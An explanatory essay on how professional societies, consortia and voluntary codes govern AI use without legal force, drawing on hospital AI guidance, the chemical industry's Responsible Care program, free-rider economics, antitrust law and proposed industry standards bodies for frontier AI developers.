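# How well professional societies, industry consortia and voluntary codes make AI use safer without the force of law

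## What professional societies, consortia and voluntary codes can do without law

Professional societies, industry groups and companies write many of the rules for using artificial intelligence (AI), and no government compels anyone to follow them. This is called self-regulation because the people or firms expected to follow the rules also make and oversee them. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and physicians ran parts of their work this way long before AI. American hospitals now do the same with AI tools.

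An 80-bed hospital might want to buy a program that estimates which patients will return within a month of going home, so that nurses can decide whom to telephone. Someone should first check whether the program is accurate for this hospital's patients, who may be older or poorer than the people whose records the vendor used to build it. When the hospital hires a physician, it relies on a state licensing agency to vouch for her competence. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a December 2025 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, that no such agency exists for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, but many of the decision-support tools inside a hospital's records software fall outside that review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on federal health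 policy.

The American Medical Association has issued statements on AI. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and CHAI, a coalition of clinicians and companies, published a longer document, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The two bodies advise hospitals to put a person with technical expertise in charge and to ask the vendor how it tested the tool and whether it will test it again on patients like their own. They also advise hospitals to keep measuring performance after launch, checking most often the tools that drive clinical decisions, and to report safety problems confidentially to an independent organization.

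When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, a hospital could skip all of this and keep its accreditation. Some hospitals might have had little choice, because the researchers doubt that a small hospital has the staff or money for an independent check of a tool's biases. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds.

### Who writes the rules, and for whom

A professional society, such as the American Medical Association, is a membership body of individual practitioners that issues guidance and codes of conduct. A consortium is a group of organizations in one sector that agree on common practices. One example is the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which was founded by clinicians and has worked with hospitals, technology companies, startups and patient groups on shared practices for health AI. A voluntary code is a set of written rules, from any source, that no law requires anyone to adopt.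 The National Academy of Medicine's AI Code of Conduct is an example, and the Joint Commission drew on its principles when it prepared the hospital guidance.

These rules are meant for different people and organizations. Medical societies write for individual physicians, who decide whether to trust a score for a particular patient. The Joint Commission and CHAI wrote for deployers, the organizations that use AI, and they state explicitly that they do not aim to direct how developers build the tools. Developers have made their own promises, including the commitments that leading AI companies gave the White House in 2023.

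The choice of audience matters because the knowledge needed for a safety check is split among the vendor, the hospital and the physician. The vendor knows what data went into the tool, the hospital can find out how the tool performs on its own wards, and the physician can see when a score makes no sense for a particular patient. A hospital may follow the guidance fully, ask the vendor for its test results, and get nothing, because the vendor never agreed to the guidance. Palmieri and colleagues also expect that a physician facing a lawsuit could cite the same document to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job.

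### What such bodies can use in place of law

The mildest way to make AI use safer without law is to provide information. Many hospitals would test a tool if they knew how, and a good checklist spares each of them from having to work out a method alone. Training reaches the staff who will use the tool, and the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend tailoring that training to each role. Both checklists and training depend on practitioners who are already willing to follow them.

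Peer pressure and the threat of losing membership are meant for those less willing to comply. Colleagues who compare results can embarrass a laggard, and a society can expel a member, though the member often loses little by leaving. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) drew on his studies of the American chemical industry to explain why trade associations are weak enforcers. Antitrust law keeps firms from jointly boycotting a competitor, and fines among competitors would also raise antitrust concerns. A firm that faces punishment can resign, and the association depends on the support of the companies it would have to punish.

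Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organization, product or person meets a standard. In a 2022 study for Microsoft on voluntary AI schemes, RAND Europe separated labels and certificates from codes of conduct. A certificate rests on set criteria that someone usually audits against, while a code sets out principles and its signatories may never be checked. The audit gives a certificate its value, but the researchers warned that its cost could put off smaller businesses. The Joint Commission now offers hospitals a voluntary certificate for responsible AI use.

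A gatekeeper is a private party that controls access to something practitioners need, such as publication, insurance or customers. When a gatekeeper adopts a voluntary rule, the rule becomes a condition of doing business without legislation. The Joint Commission could, in effect, make its own guidance mandatory overnight, because hospitals need accreditation to bill public and private insurers. Hospitals are also gatekeepers, because vendors need their business. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require information from vendors in the purchase contract and to request it again at every model update.

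This is by far the strongest means on the list, which is why it is the most contested. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories that would vet algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration favored the approach. The Trump administration opposes it, and the worry is that a coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and in effect act as a regulator.

### How a guideline reaches the courtroom

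Suppose the readmission score rates a patient as low risk, nobody phones him, and he dies at home. His family sues for negligence, and the court must decide whether the hospital met the standard of care, which is the level of caution expected of a competent practitioner. If no statute sets that level for the tool, lawyers on both sides look for evidence of what careful hospitals do. Courts have accepted guidance from reputable organizations as part of that evidence, and Palmieri and colleagues think the Joint Commission and CHAI document will plausibly affect liability in the same way. If the hospital never tested the tool on its own patients, the family's lawyer can ask why it didn't follow its accreditor's recommendation to do so.

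The guideline can persuade a court but does not bind it. A judge or jury may find it too demanding, and courts may make allowance for a small hospital's resources. A legislature can go further and enact a safe harbor, a rule that removes some liability for those who follow a named standard.

Defendants can use guidelines too, as when a hospital with a bad outcome shows that it followed the recommended steps. Lenox observed that a polluting company with a worse record than its peers could still point to the management practices it shared with them as evidence that it had not been willfully negligent. Membership then works like insurance, which appeals most to those who expect to need it. This is one source of adverse selection, the tendency of poor performers to join a program because membership hides their record.

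Lawsuits are limited as a way to make AI safer because they come after the harm, and only if the family learns that software played a part. They help mainly through the precautions hospitals take beforehand because their lawyers and insurers have read the guideline.

### Four levels of evidence

Claims that a voluntary rule "works" can mean very different things. The evidence for them comes at four levels, here with the hospital as the example:

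1. A body publishes the rule. The Joint Commission and CHAI put their guidance online.
2. Practitioners adopt it on paper. The hospital's board approves an AI policy that repeats the guidance.
3. Practice changes. Staff test the readmission score on local records, find that it misjudges patients over 80, and stop using it for them.
4. Harm falls. Fewer patients suffer because of a wrong score.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. RAND Europe found that many AI labels and codes had yet to gain wide acceptance, so they had barely got past the first level. An organization can also accept a rule on paper without changing its practice, which is called symbolic adoption. Even a real change in practice may not help patients if it involves testing for the wrong fault.

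When the Joint Commission (2025) announced its partnership with CHAI, it spoke of bringing AI guidance to over 80% of US healthcare organizations and programs. That figure measures the guidance's reach, not its effect. Palmieri and colleagues cite a survey result that is closer to the third level. Among hospitals using AI, 61% had checked a tool's accuracy locally, and 44% had checked it for bias on their own data. The survey appeared before the guidance, so it can serve as a baseline. To credit the guidance with a change, researchers would have to repeat the survey and rule out other causes.

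Someone also has to keep records and let outsiders see them. Medicare, the federal health insurance program, is piloting AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed the cases. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing under public records law. That law usually doesn't cover a private association's files.

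### When members look safer than they are

The most common mistake in reading this evidence is to overlook selection effects, crediting a program with differences between members and non-members that existed before the members joined.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same AI tool equally often. Half have plenty of safety staff and make 2 errors per 1,000 uses. The other half are short-staffed and make 6. A voluntary safety program opens that changes nothing at the hospitals that join. It requires a lot of paperwork, so 80 of the well-staffed hospitals join, but only 20 of the short-staffed ones do.

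| | Well-staffed hospitals (2 errors per 1,000) | Short-staffed hospitals (6 errors per 1,000) | Average errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 80 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Non-members | 20 | 80 | 5.2 |

Members average (80 × 2 + 20 × 6) ÷ 100 = 2.8 errors per 1,000, and the same calculation for non-members gives 5.2. A press release could truthfully announce that members make 46% fewer errors, but the whole gap arises because the hospitals that joined were more often well staffed. Well-staffed hospitals make 2 errors per 1,000 whether or not they are members, and short-staffed hospitals make 6.

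Comparing members before and after they join avoids this error but introduces another. If the vendor improves the software and errors fall by a quarter everywhere, the members' rate drops from 2.8 to 2.1 and the program seems to be responsible, even though the non-members' rate also drops, from 5.2 to 3.9. A fair test therefore compares the change among members with the change among similar non-members. Even that can mislead if the hospitals that joined were already improving faster than the rest.

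Selection can also make a program look worse than it is. Lenox reports that dirtier firms tended to join the chemical industry's safety program. If short-staffed hospitals had outnumbered the others 80 to 20 among members, the members would have started at 5.2 errors and the non-members at 2.8. A program that then cut its members' errors by a quarter would have brought them down to 3.9, which is still higher than the non-members' 2.8.

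### What US law requires in December 2026

Congress has not passed a general AI law. Ordinary laws on negligence, consumer protection and civil rights apply to AI, and other rules vary by sector and state.

Federal requirements for hospital tools are shrinking. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016 and that the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026. Since January 2025, the federal office that certifies health records software has also required vendors of certified products to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, including its training data, known limits and performance. In October 2026 the office abolished this requirement, effective December 28, arguing that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and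 that the burden discouraged investment. Most public commenters objected, some because they said the real readers were the hospital teams that choose and oversee the tools. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the federal nondiscrimination rule is the only federal requirement left for many tools outside FDA review. The 80-bed hospital can still ask its vendor for the 31 facts, but from December 28 no federal rule will require the vendor to have them ready.

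The disclosure duty was part of a certification scheme that ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the new rule, describes as voluntary. Vendors sought certification because hospitals rely on certified software to take part in certain Medicare programs.

A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, will require companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about them in areas such as employment, insurance or health care. Companies must also explain an adverse decision to the person affected within 30 days. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that hospitals and other organizations under the federal health privacy law are exempt from many of these duties, except when they use such systems for employment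 decisions. They must still give patients a general notice about their use of AI.

The developers of the largest models face more specific duties. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). These developers must write and publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will add yearly outside audits from 2028. None of the three laws covers whether a readmission score works in an 80-bed hospital.

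Much of the everyday use of AI is therefore left to voluntary rules, and there are three main views of what they can achieve. Some people think practitioner communities can govern their own members, because people who share a craft and a reputation will teach, watch and correct one another. Others think voluntary rules change conduct only when someone outside the group can penalize violations. Critics argue that the rules mainly serve the industry, by persuading legislators and the public that no binding law is needed.

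## The view that practitioner communities can govern their own members

People who believe that practitioners can govern themselves usually start by arguing that practitioners know things legislators don't. For example, a nurse who telephones discharged patients every week soon learns which ones the readmission score flags for no good reason. Bowen (2019) summarizes the economic version of this argument, which is that self-regulation can reach public goals more cheaply than government can because the people making the decisions have the best information and expertise.

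Outsiders know even less about the most advanced AI. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that judging a model's risks requires details of its training and safety tests that companies keep secret or that only their engineers know from experience. A government agency that obtained these details would still struggle to hire people who could interpret them. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes the companies' conduct but grants that there was a reasonable case for letting them lead.

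Practitioners' knowledge has gaps, though. The nurse phones only the patients the score flags, so she learns little about those it wrongly rates as safe.

The second premise is that professional bodies can act faster than legislatures, since a committee can revise a guideline at its next meeting while a legislature may need years. Thomas's example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate one another under government supervision. Its minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the government then has 60 days to reverse them. Every brokerage must belong to FINRA by law, so the example supports rules written by an industry but provides little evidence about voluntary ones. Companies can also drop a voluntary rule quickly. Thomas reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently gave up a safety guarantee for new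 models because competitors had made no such promise.

Knowledge and speed help a community write good rules, but they don't make anyone follow them. The view's third premise is that practitioners will follow the rules because they care what their peers think. A surgeon needs colleagues to refer patients to her, and an engineer's next job may depend on what former coworkers say about him.

### How peers change conduct without formal penalties

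The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) proposed a theory of how this pressure works in *The iron cage revisited*, an essay first published in 1983. They described coercive, normative and mimetic processes that make organizations in the same field grow alike. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, applied all three to Responsible Care, the code that the main American chemical trade association adopted in 1989 and made a condition of membership.

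Coercion can be informal. King and Lenox note that a company lagging behind its peers is embarrassed when its record comes up, even in a closed meeting of chief executives. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that the chemical association went further over time. In 1996 its board began giving the names of lagging members to one of its committees, and board members and staff urged those firms to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send everyone the list. A hospital could similarly show its department heads a chart of who has tested their AI tools.

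Norms work when people come to want to do what a rule requires. Suppose a hospital analyst has tested every new tool on local records for two years, and her manager, in a hurry, tells her to skip the test because nobody will check. She refuses because she now regards an untested tool as unfinished work. King and Lenox saw signs of new norms in the text of Responsible Care, which extended a company's responsibility beyond its plants to the whole life of its products. But the text shows only what the association hoped its members would value, and better evidence would be what members do when a shortcut is easy and nobody is looking.

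Members can copy one another's good practices without being shamed or convinced into it. A small hospital that doesn't know how to test a readmission score can use a larger hospital's method on its own records. The chemical association held workshops for this purpose. King and Lenox expect good practice to spread this way when it also benefits whoever adopts it. A hospital that loses money on readmissions has more reason to copy a test that makes the score more accurate than a costly test for errors that affect only a few patients.

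DiMaggio and Powell sought to explain why organizations become similar, not why they improve. Hospitals can copy a poor checklist as easily as a good one, and once they all have the same paperwork, outsiders have more trouble identifying the careless ones.

### When one firm's accident harms the others

One reason a company might spend money to make its rivals safer is that they share a reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* gives the example of contaminated spinach, which hurt sales of all salad products, including those of growers with clean fields, because customers could not tell the growers apart. Governments and insurers sometimes treat an industry as a single group too. When the US government could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup. A careful firm in such an industry loses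 money from its rivals' accidents, so it has a selfish reason to police them.

Barnett and King tested the argument in 2008 on the American chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. If the theory was right, later accidents at one chemical firm should have hurt other firms more than before, and Responsible Care should have reduced the damage.

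The researchers searched newspaper archives from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions and leaks. They left out Bhopal, accidents that injured nobody, and accidents that coincided with other major company news, which left 92. For each of 735 firms with chemical operations, they estimated how its shares usually moved with the stock market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern in the five days after an accident elsewhere. For example, if a share normally moves in step with the market but gains 0.4% while the market gains 1%, it has gained 0.6 percentage points less than expected.

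| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same branch of the industry |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | negligible |

The firms that had accidents lost 1.01% on average over the whole period, so between 1985 and 1989 bystander firms lost about as much as a typical firm that had an accident. Barnett and King also found that the later improvement came from accidents at member firms, which now did less damage to other firms. Members got no more protection than non-members, but they stayed in the program when they could have been free riders.

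The study is good evidence that chemical firms shared a reputation, but it has two limitations. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, and there is no second industry for comparison, so some other change around 1990 might explain part of the recovery. The researchers checked whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal and found no sign of it.

A smaller loss on the stock market does not prove that the plants became safer, because the figures measure the damage to other firms per accident and would look the same if accidents had become twice as frequent. Share prices reflect expected profits, which depend on how customers, neighbors and regulators react. Under Responsible Care, companies gave thousands of plant tours and the association spent millions on advertising. A resident who has toured a plant may be calmer about the next fire, even if fires are just as likely.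 Barnett and King suggest outreach as the explanation, partly because earlier studies had found that members did not cut pollution faster than other firms, but they did not measure the outreach directly.

This is awkward for the theory, because firms that share a reputation have a reason to protect it, but they will do so by advertising if that costs less than inspecting their rivals' plants.

### Rees on industrial communities and Ostrom on shared resources

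Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, thought that an industry could govern itself better if it became a community. His 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* examines the institute that American nuclear plant operators founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The title echoes the institute's first chairman, who said that each plant's license holder was a hostage of every other. Rees judged the institute a surprising success and called its approach communitarian regulation.

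This view has three parts. The members need what Rees calls an industrial morality, a shared idea of good conduct that is specific enough to judge a particular plant by. They also need pressure from peers who know the work and notice lapses. Finally, each company has to build responsibility for good conduct into its jobs, budgets and training, so that it survives a change of managers. Rees (1997) applied the idea to Responsible Care in *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry*. Chemical companies buy much of the industry's output from one another, so the companies that criticize a careless supplier may also be its customers.

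Rees expected communities to need some help or pressure from outside. In a 1997 article, he and Gunningham argued that self-regulation can work "at least in some contexts" and that economists had overlooked this by studying individuals instead of groups. But they also discussed outside pressure and the roles of the state and third parties.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom supplied much of the evidence that groups can restrain themselves. In a shared fishery, each boat keeps all of its extra catch and bears only a fraction of the damage to the stock, so many theorists expected ruin unless the state took control or someone owned the fish. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that used fisheries, forests and groundwater, and found some that had managed them for generations. She identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet:

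1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users contribute is in proportion to what they take.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offense.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
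7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is large, small groups work within bigger ones.

Ostrom's list includes both monitoring and penalties. The fishers she studied did without a distant regulator, but they watched and punished each other, so her work lends little support to a code that nobody checks. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King takes a similar view of industry programs. He puts a direct way to punish violators first among an effective program's needs, followed by impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

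A reputation also differs from a fishery in that it can recover without any change in the industry's conduct, whereas fish stocks recover only if people catch fewer fish.

### Whether the users of AI form a community

AI deployers fit Ostrom's conditions poorly. They fail the first, a clear boundary around the group, because any business can become a deployer by buying a subscription. They are also numerous, with thousands of hospitals in the United States alone. A dentist and a bank that both use AI to answer customers may share no association and have no reason to care about each other's opinion. Hospitals as a group come closer to meeting the conditions because they have an accreditor and associations, and most will still exist in ten years, which gives reputations time to form.

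Hospitals, however, cannot easily see one another's conduct. Fishers can watch the other boats come in, but a hospital cannot tell whether another tested its readmission score or only wrote a policy about testing. Vendors' updates make this harder, since last year's test may be a poor guide to this year's software. Peer pressure among hospitals would probably require shared test results, or visits by colleagues from other hospitals who can read the records.

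It is also unclear how much one hospital's failures hurt the reputation of others. Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written codes of environmental practice. Most of the seven represented industries that the public distrusted and saw as a single block, and a few very large firms dominated the chemical, oil and forestry industries. Drug makers also had widely publicized harms but no such code, which Nash attributes to patients feeling the benefits of medicines firsthand. Hospitals are probably more like the drug makers, because patients know their own hospital and, if a score fails at another one, may blame that hospital or the vendor.

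The developers of the most powerful models are a better fit. Thomas expects a body for them to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 brokerages in FINRA. When he wrote in April 2026, every major American developer except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. A dozen chief executives can know one another personally, and the public may well blame all of them for one company's disaster. But much of their safety testing happens out of sight, before a model's release, and the membership could change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Chinese company Moonshot had shocked the world with its Kimi K3 model. An American industry body would have little influence over such a company.

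### Who argues for self-regulation of AI now

BBB National Programs, a US nonprofit, advocates self-regulation and runs self-regulation programs for several industries. It also holds a yearly meeting on "soft law", meaning rules without legal force. In Smith's *Reflections from the 2025 Soft Law Summit*, the head of the organization's research center describes such rules as the basis of trust between fast-moving industries and slower governments. Its chief executive called soft law "a tool for responsible governance in a world that cannot wait". BBB National Programs' *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation* presents it as a lasting strategy and cites the Frontier Model Forum as an example in AI. The organization would gain work if more industries agreed, and it discloses that the head of an advertisers' association sits on its board. Smith also quotes a less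 committed speaker, the law professor Aram Gavoor, who noted that many critics consider soft law toothless and who would prefer to combine it with binding law.

The other advocates lead AI companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on FINRA. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kellerman, in *AI*, quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby's summary of the reasoning, which again rests on knowledge and speed. Mallaby says self-regulation offers the best chance of getting a well-funded and technically skilled safety team without waiting years. Fortune reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who had endorsed the idea.

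Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the body Hassabis proposed as federally overseen, with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling in the market. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the first day. Axios also pointed out that the largest developers stood to gain from certification, since they already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a process that startups would find much harder.

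By September the plan had moved closer to pure self-regulation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies' work on the project. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they meant to start the body without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

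The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. When Stan wrote in late September, the companies had not said what the authority could do to a member that broke the rules.

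## The view that voluntary rules need an outside penalty

People who hold this view would decide what happens to a member that breaks the rules before settling anything else about the planned AI authority. They grant that practitioners know the work best and often care what colleagues think, but argue that a company can share those values and still lose money by acting on them while its rivals don't. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by leaving the effort to the rest.

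### Ten firms with one reputation

Suppose ten companies sell similar AI tools to hospitals, and each can spend $3 million a year on safety testing. Hospitals can't tell the vendors apart, so one firm's testing improves the reputation of all ten and is worth $1 million to each, including the firm that paid.

| Other firms that test | Profit if this firm tests | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
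| 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |

If all ten firms test, each receives 10, spends 3 and keeps 7. A firm that stops testing saves 3 and loses only the 1 that its own testing brought it, so it gains 2 whatever the others do. All ten can work this out, so nobody tests and each firm ends up with 0 instead of 7. Benefiting from a shared effort without paying for it is called free riding.

Real companies deal with one another year after year, so they can threaten to retaliate if one stops testing. If the other nine would respond by stopping for good, a firm that stopped would collect 9 once and then nothing, instead of 7 every year. It would keep testing as long as it valued profit next year at more than about 22% of the same profit this year (2 ÷ 9). Ostrom's fishers also had the advantage of a long future together. But the threat works only if firms can see who has stopped, and the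 nine who carry it out lose their own profits too.

One very large firm might pay for safety testing by itself. If it has 40% of the market, it collects 4 of the 10 that each firm's testing is worth to the industry. Testing costs it 3, so it gains 1 even if no other firm tests, and the other nine share the remaining 6 for free. The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) as the exploitation of the great by the small. However, the large firm tests only its own tools, so those of the other nine remain untested. Few firms may be large enough to gain from testing alone.

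The model underestimates participation in voluntary programs in some industries. It predicts that chemical companies would have left Responsible Care, because the program protected non-members just as well, but they stayed. Some may have valued their neighbors' goodwill, or found it easy to belong because they could join without changing much.

### Catching a firm that only pretends

An outside penalty can remove a firm's incentive to skip its tests. Let p be the chance that an inspector catches a firm that skips them, and F the penalty. Skipping gains the firm 2 and costs it pF on average, so the firm does at least as well by testing when pF is at least 2. A penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch every offender, but if they catch one in ten, it has to be 20, almost three times what a firm earns in a year when everyone complies. A small vendor might go bankrupt before it paid that much.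 If the most that anyone can collect from a firm is 7, inspectors need to catch at least 29% of offenders.

Violations tend to be hard to detect under self-regulation because so much of the work happens inside the company. A vendor can test its readmission score on a few easy cases and report that it validated the tool. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) notes that regulators can hardly judge internal monitoring they never see, and that some companies use self-regulation to hide wrongdoing.

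A careful company can't do much to set itself apart by joining a program that careless companies can join as easily. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a waste reduction program, WasteWise, that let participants decide how much time and money to spend. According to Toffel and Short, a company could meet its requirements by filling in a short online form. Another EPA program gave members posters and press release templates regardless of their results. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from such publicity, so they may be the most likely to join, a problem known as adverse selection.

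A program can separate careful companies from careless ones if qualifying costs the careless ones more. Suppose a careful vendor can pass an audit for 1, while a careless one would first have to spend 5 on repairs. If the certificate is worth 3 in extra sales, only the careful vendor will want it. But if the auditor accepts a written policy as proof, both can pass for 1, and a hospital can't use the certificate to tell them apart.

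### Why associations rarely punish their members

An association could punish firms itself, but the firms it would punish pay its dues and choose its leaders. Members can also free-ride on each other's efforts to punish. When the association forces one firm to do the testing it skipped, each of the other nine firms gains 1, so none of them alone would spend more than 1 on the case, even though together they gain 9.

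Expulsion seems to be the easiest sanction to impose, since the association only has to remove a name from a list. How much it hurts a vendor depends on which benefits are reserved for members. If hospitals buy only from vendors with the association's seal, an expelled vendor loses the benefit of 9 it got from the other firms' testing, and a 22% chance of detection is enough to deter shirking. If the public judges the industry as a whole, the expelled vendor keeps that benefit and no longer has to pay for tests.

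Harsher private penalties can conflict with antitrust law, as Lenox noted of the chemical industry. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to fine or boycott someone is an agreement among competitors. The US Supreme Court applied the law to a guild of dress designers in 1941, in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC*. The guild sent inspectors into shops, fined its own members and refused to supply retailers that sold copied designs. The court found the scheme illegal, even though the guild argued that it was protecting designers from piracy.

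Under antitrust law, safety doesn't excuse every restriction an association imposes. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its code of ethics had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. In 1985, after a buying cooperative expelled an office supply store, the court held that expulsion is not automatically illegal but is far more suspect when the group controls something a business needs to compete. Associations therefore face the least legal risk when expulsion does the member little harm.

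In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that his company wouldn't wait for one.

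AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

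AI companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption for most safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more of this work than the debate suggests. Companies can share a method for testing models without taking anything away from customers, but an agreement to delay releases does take something away. Penalties for members that skip a test are harder to classify, because they make a product safer and also raise a competitor's costs.

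### Companies that promised to police themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy is a test of how much companies' promises achieve when a government backs them. The agency reduces penalties for companies that agree to check their own compliance systematically and disclose the violations they find. Toffel and Short studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, a federal law on air pollution. They examined whether facilities that made this commitment had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and whether regulators then inspected them less often.

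On average, both happened. But when the researchers separated the facilities by past compliance, they found strong evidence of improvement only at those with good records, which also received what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday". Facilities with a history of violations showed no significant improvement, and regulators did not significantly relax their scrutiny of them.

The regulators apparently trusted the right facilities, but the promise did little where improvement was most needed. Selection effects are a concern here too, because a well-run facility that volunteers may already be improving. Every facility in the study was also subject to a law with inspectors and fines, so the results show what self-policing can add to enforcement but leave open what it would achieve alone. Most of the earlier studies that Toffel and Short reviewed had found little connection between joining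 a self-regulation program and measurable improvement, and the more encouraging results came from programs with monitoring and certification.

In a 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, the same researchers used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which US industrial facilities had kept their promises. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were again less likely to follow through.

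The finding about threats doesn't fit the formula pF, the chance of detection times the penalty, in which doubling either one has the same effect. Companies that sign under threat may do so to placate the regulator, then lose interest once the pressure eases. Or regulators may threaten companies they already distrust, in which case the threat didn't cause the companies' reluctance. Either way, the evidence supports frequent inspection more strongly than threatening companies into volunteering.

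### Whether penalties drive members out or silence them

Defenders of gentler programs reply that a voluntary body can't punish its members without risking losing them. A vendor that faces a fine for skipping tests can resign, and in the ten-firm example it would then earn 9 and face no inspectors. The body can keep its members only if leaving also costs them at least 2.

Pressure to comply can drive members away, and some chemical companies reportedly resigned over peer pressure alone. Whether resigning hurts a company depends on how others react. If hospitals refuse to buy from vendors outside the program, a vendor that leaves loses those sales. Web browser makers have similar power over the companies that issue website security certificates. Without outsiders who can penalize departures, a strict body may shrink to the firms that needed it least, while a lenient one keeps careless members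 whose names on its list mislead the hospitals that consult it.

The other reply is that penalties can discourage candor. Suppose a vendor discovers a fault in its own tool. If the penalty is 20 and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is 2, while an honest report brings the full 20. The vendor does better by reporting only if the body cuts the penalty by more than 90% for those who come forward. If inspectors found half of all hidden faults, the expected penalty for keeping quiet would be 10, and a cut of just over half would be enough. Heavy penalties combined with weak inspection therefore discourage candor the most.

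The Audit Policy uses such a discount, and Toffel and Short list other federal agencies that offer leniency for self-reported fraud or other illegal conduct. Their results suggest that disclosure and penalties can coexist, at least at companies with clean records, but can't show how many facilities would have stayed silent without the discount. Even with a generous discount, a vendor that never looks for faults can truthfully say it has none to report. That is a reason to require regular tests, as the Audit Policy does, instead of only rewarding self-reporting.

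### A self-regulatory organization for AI

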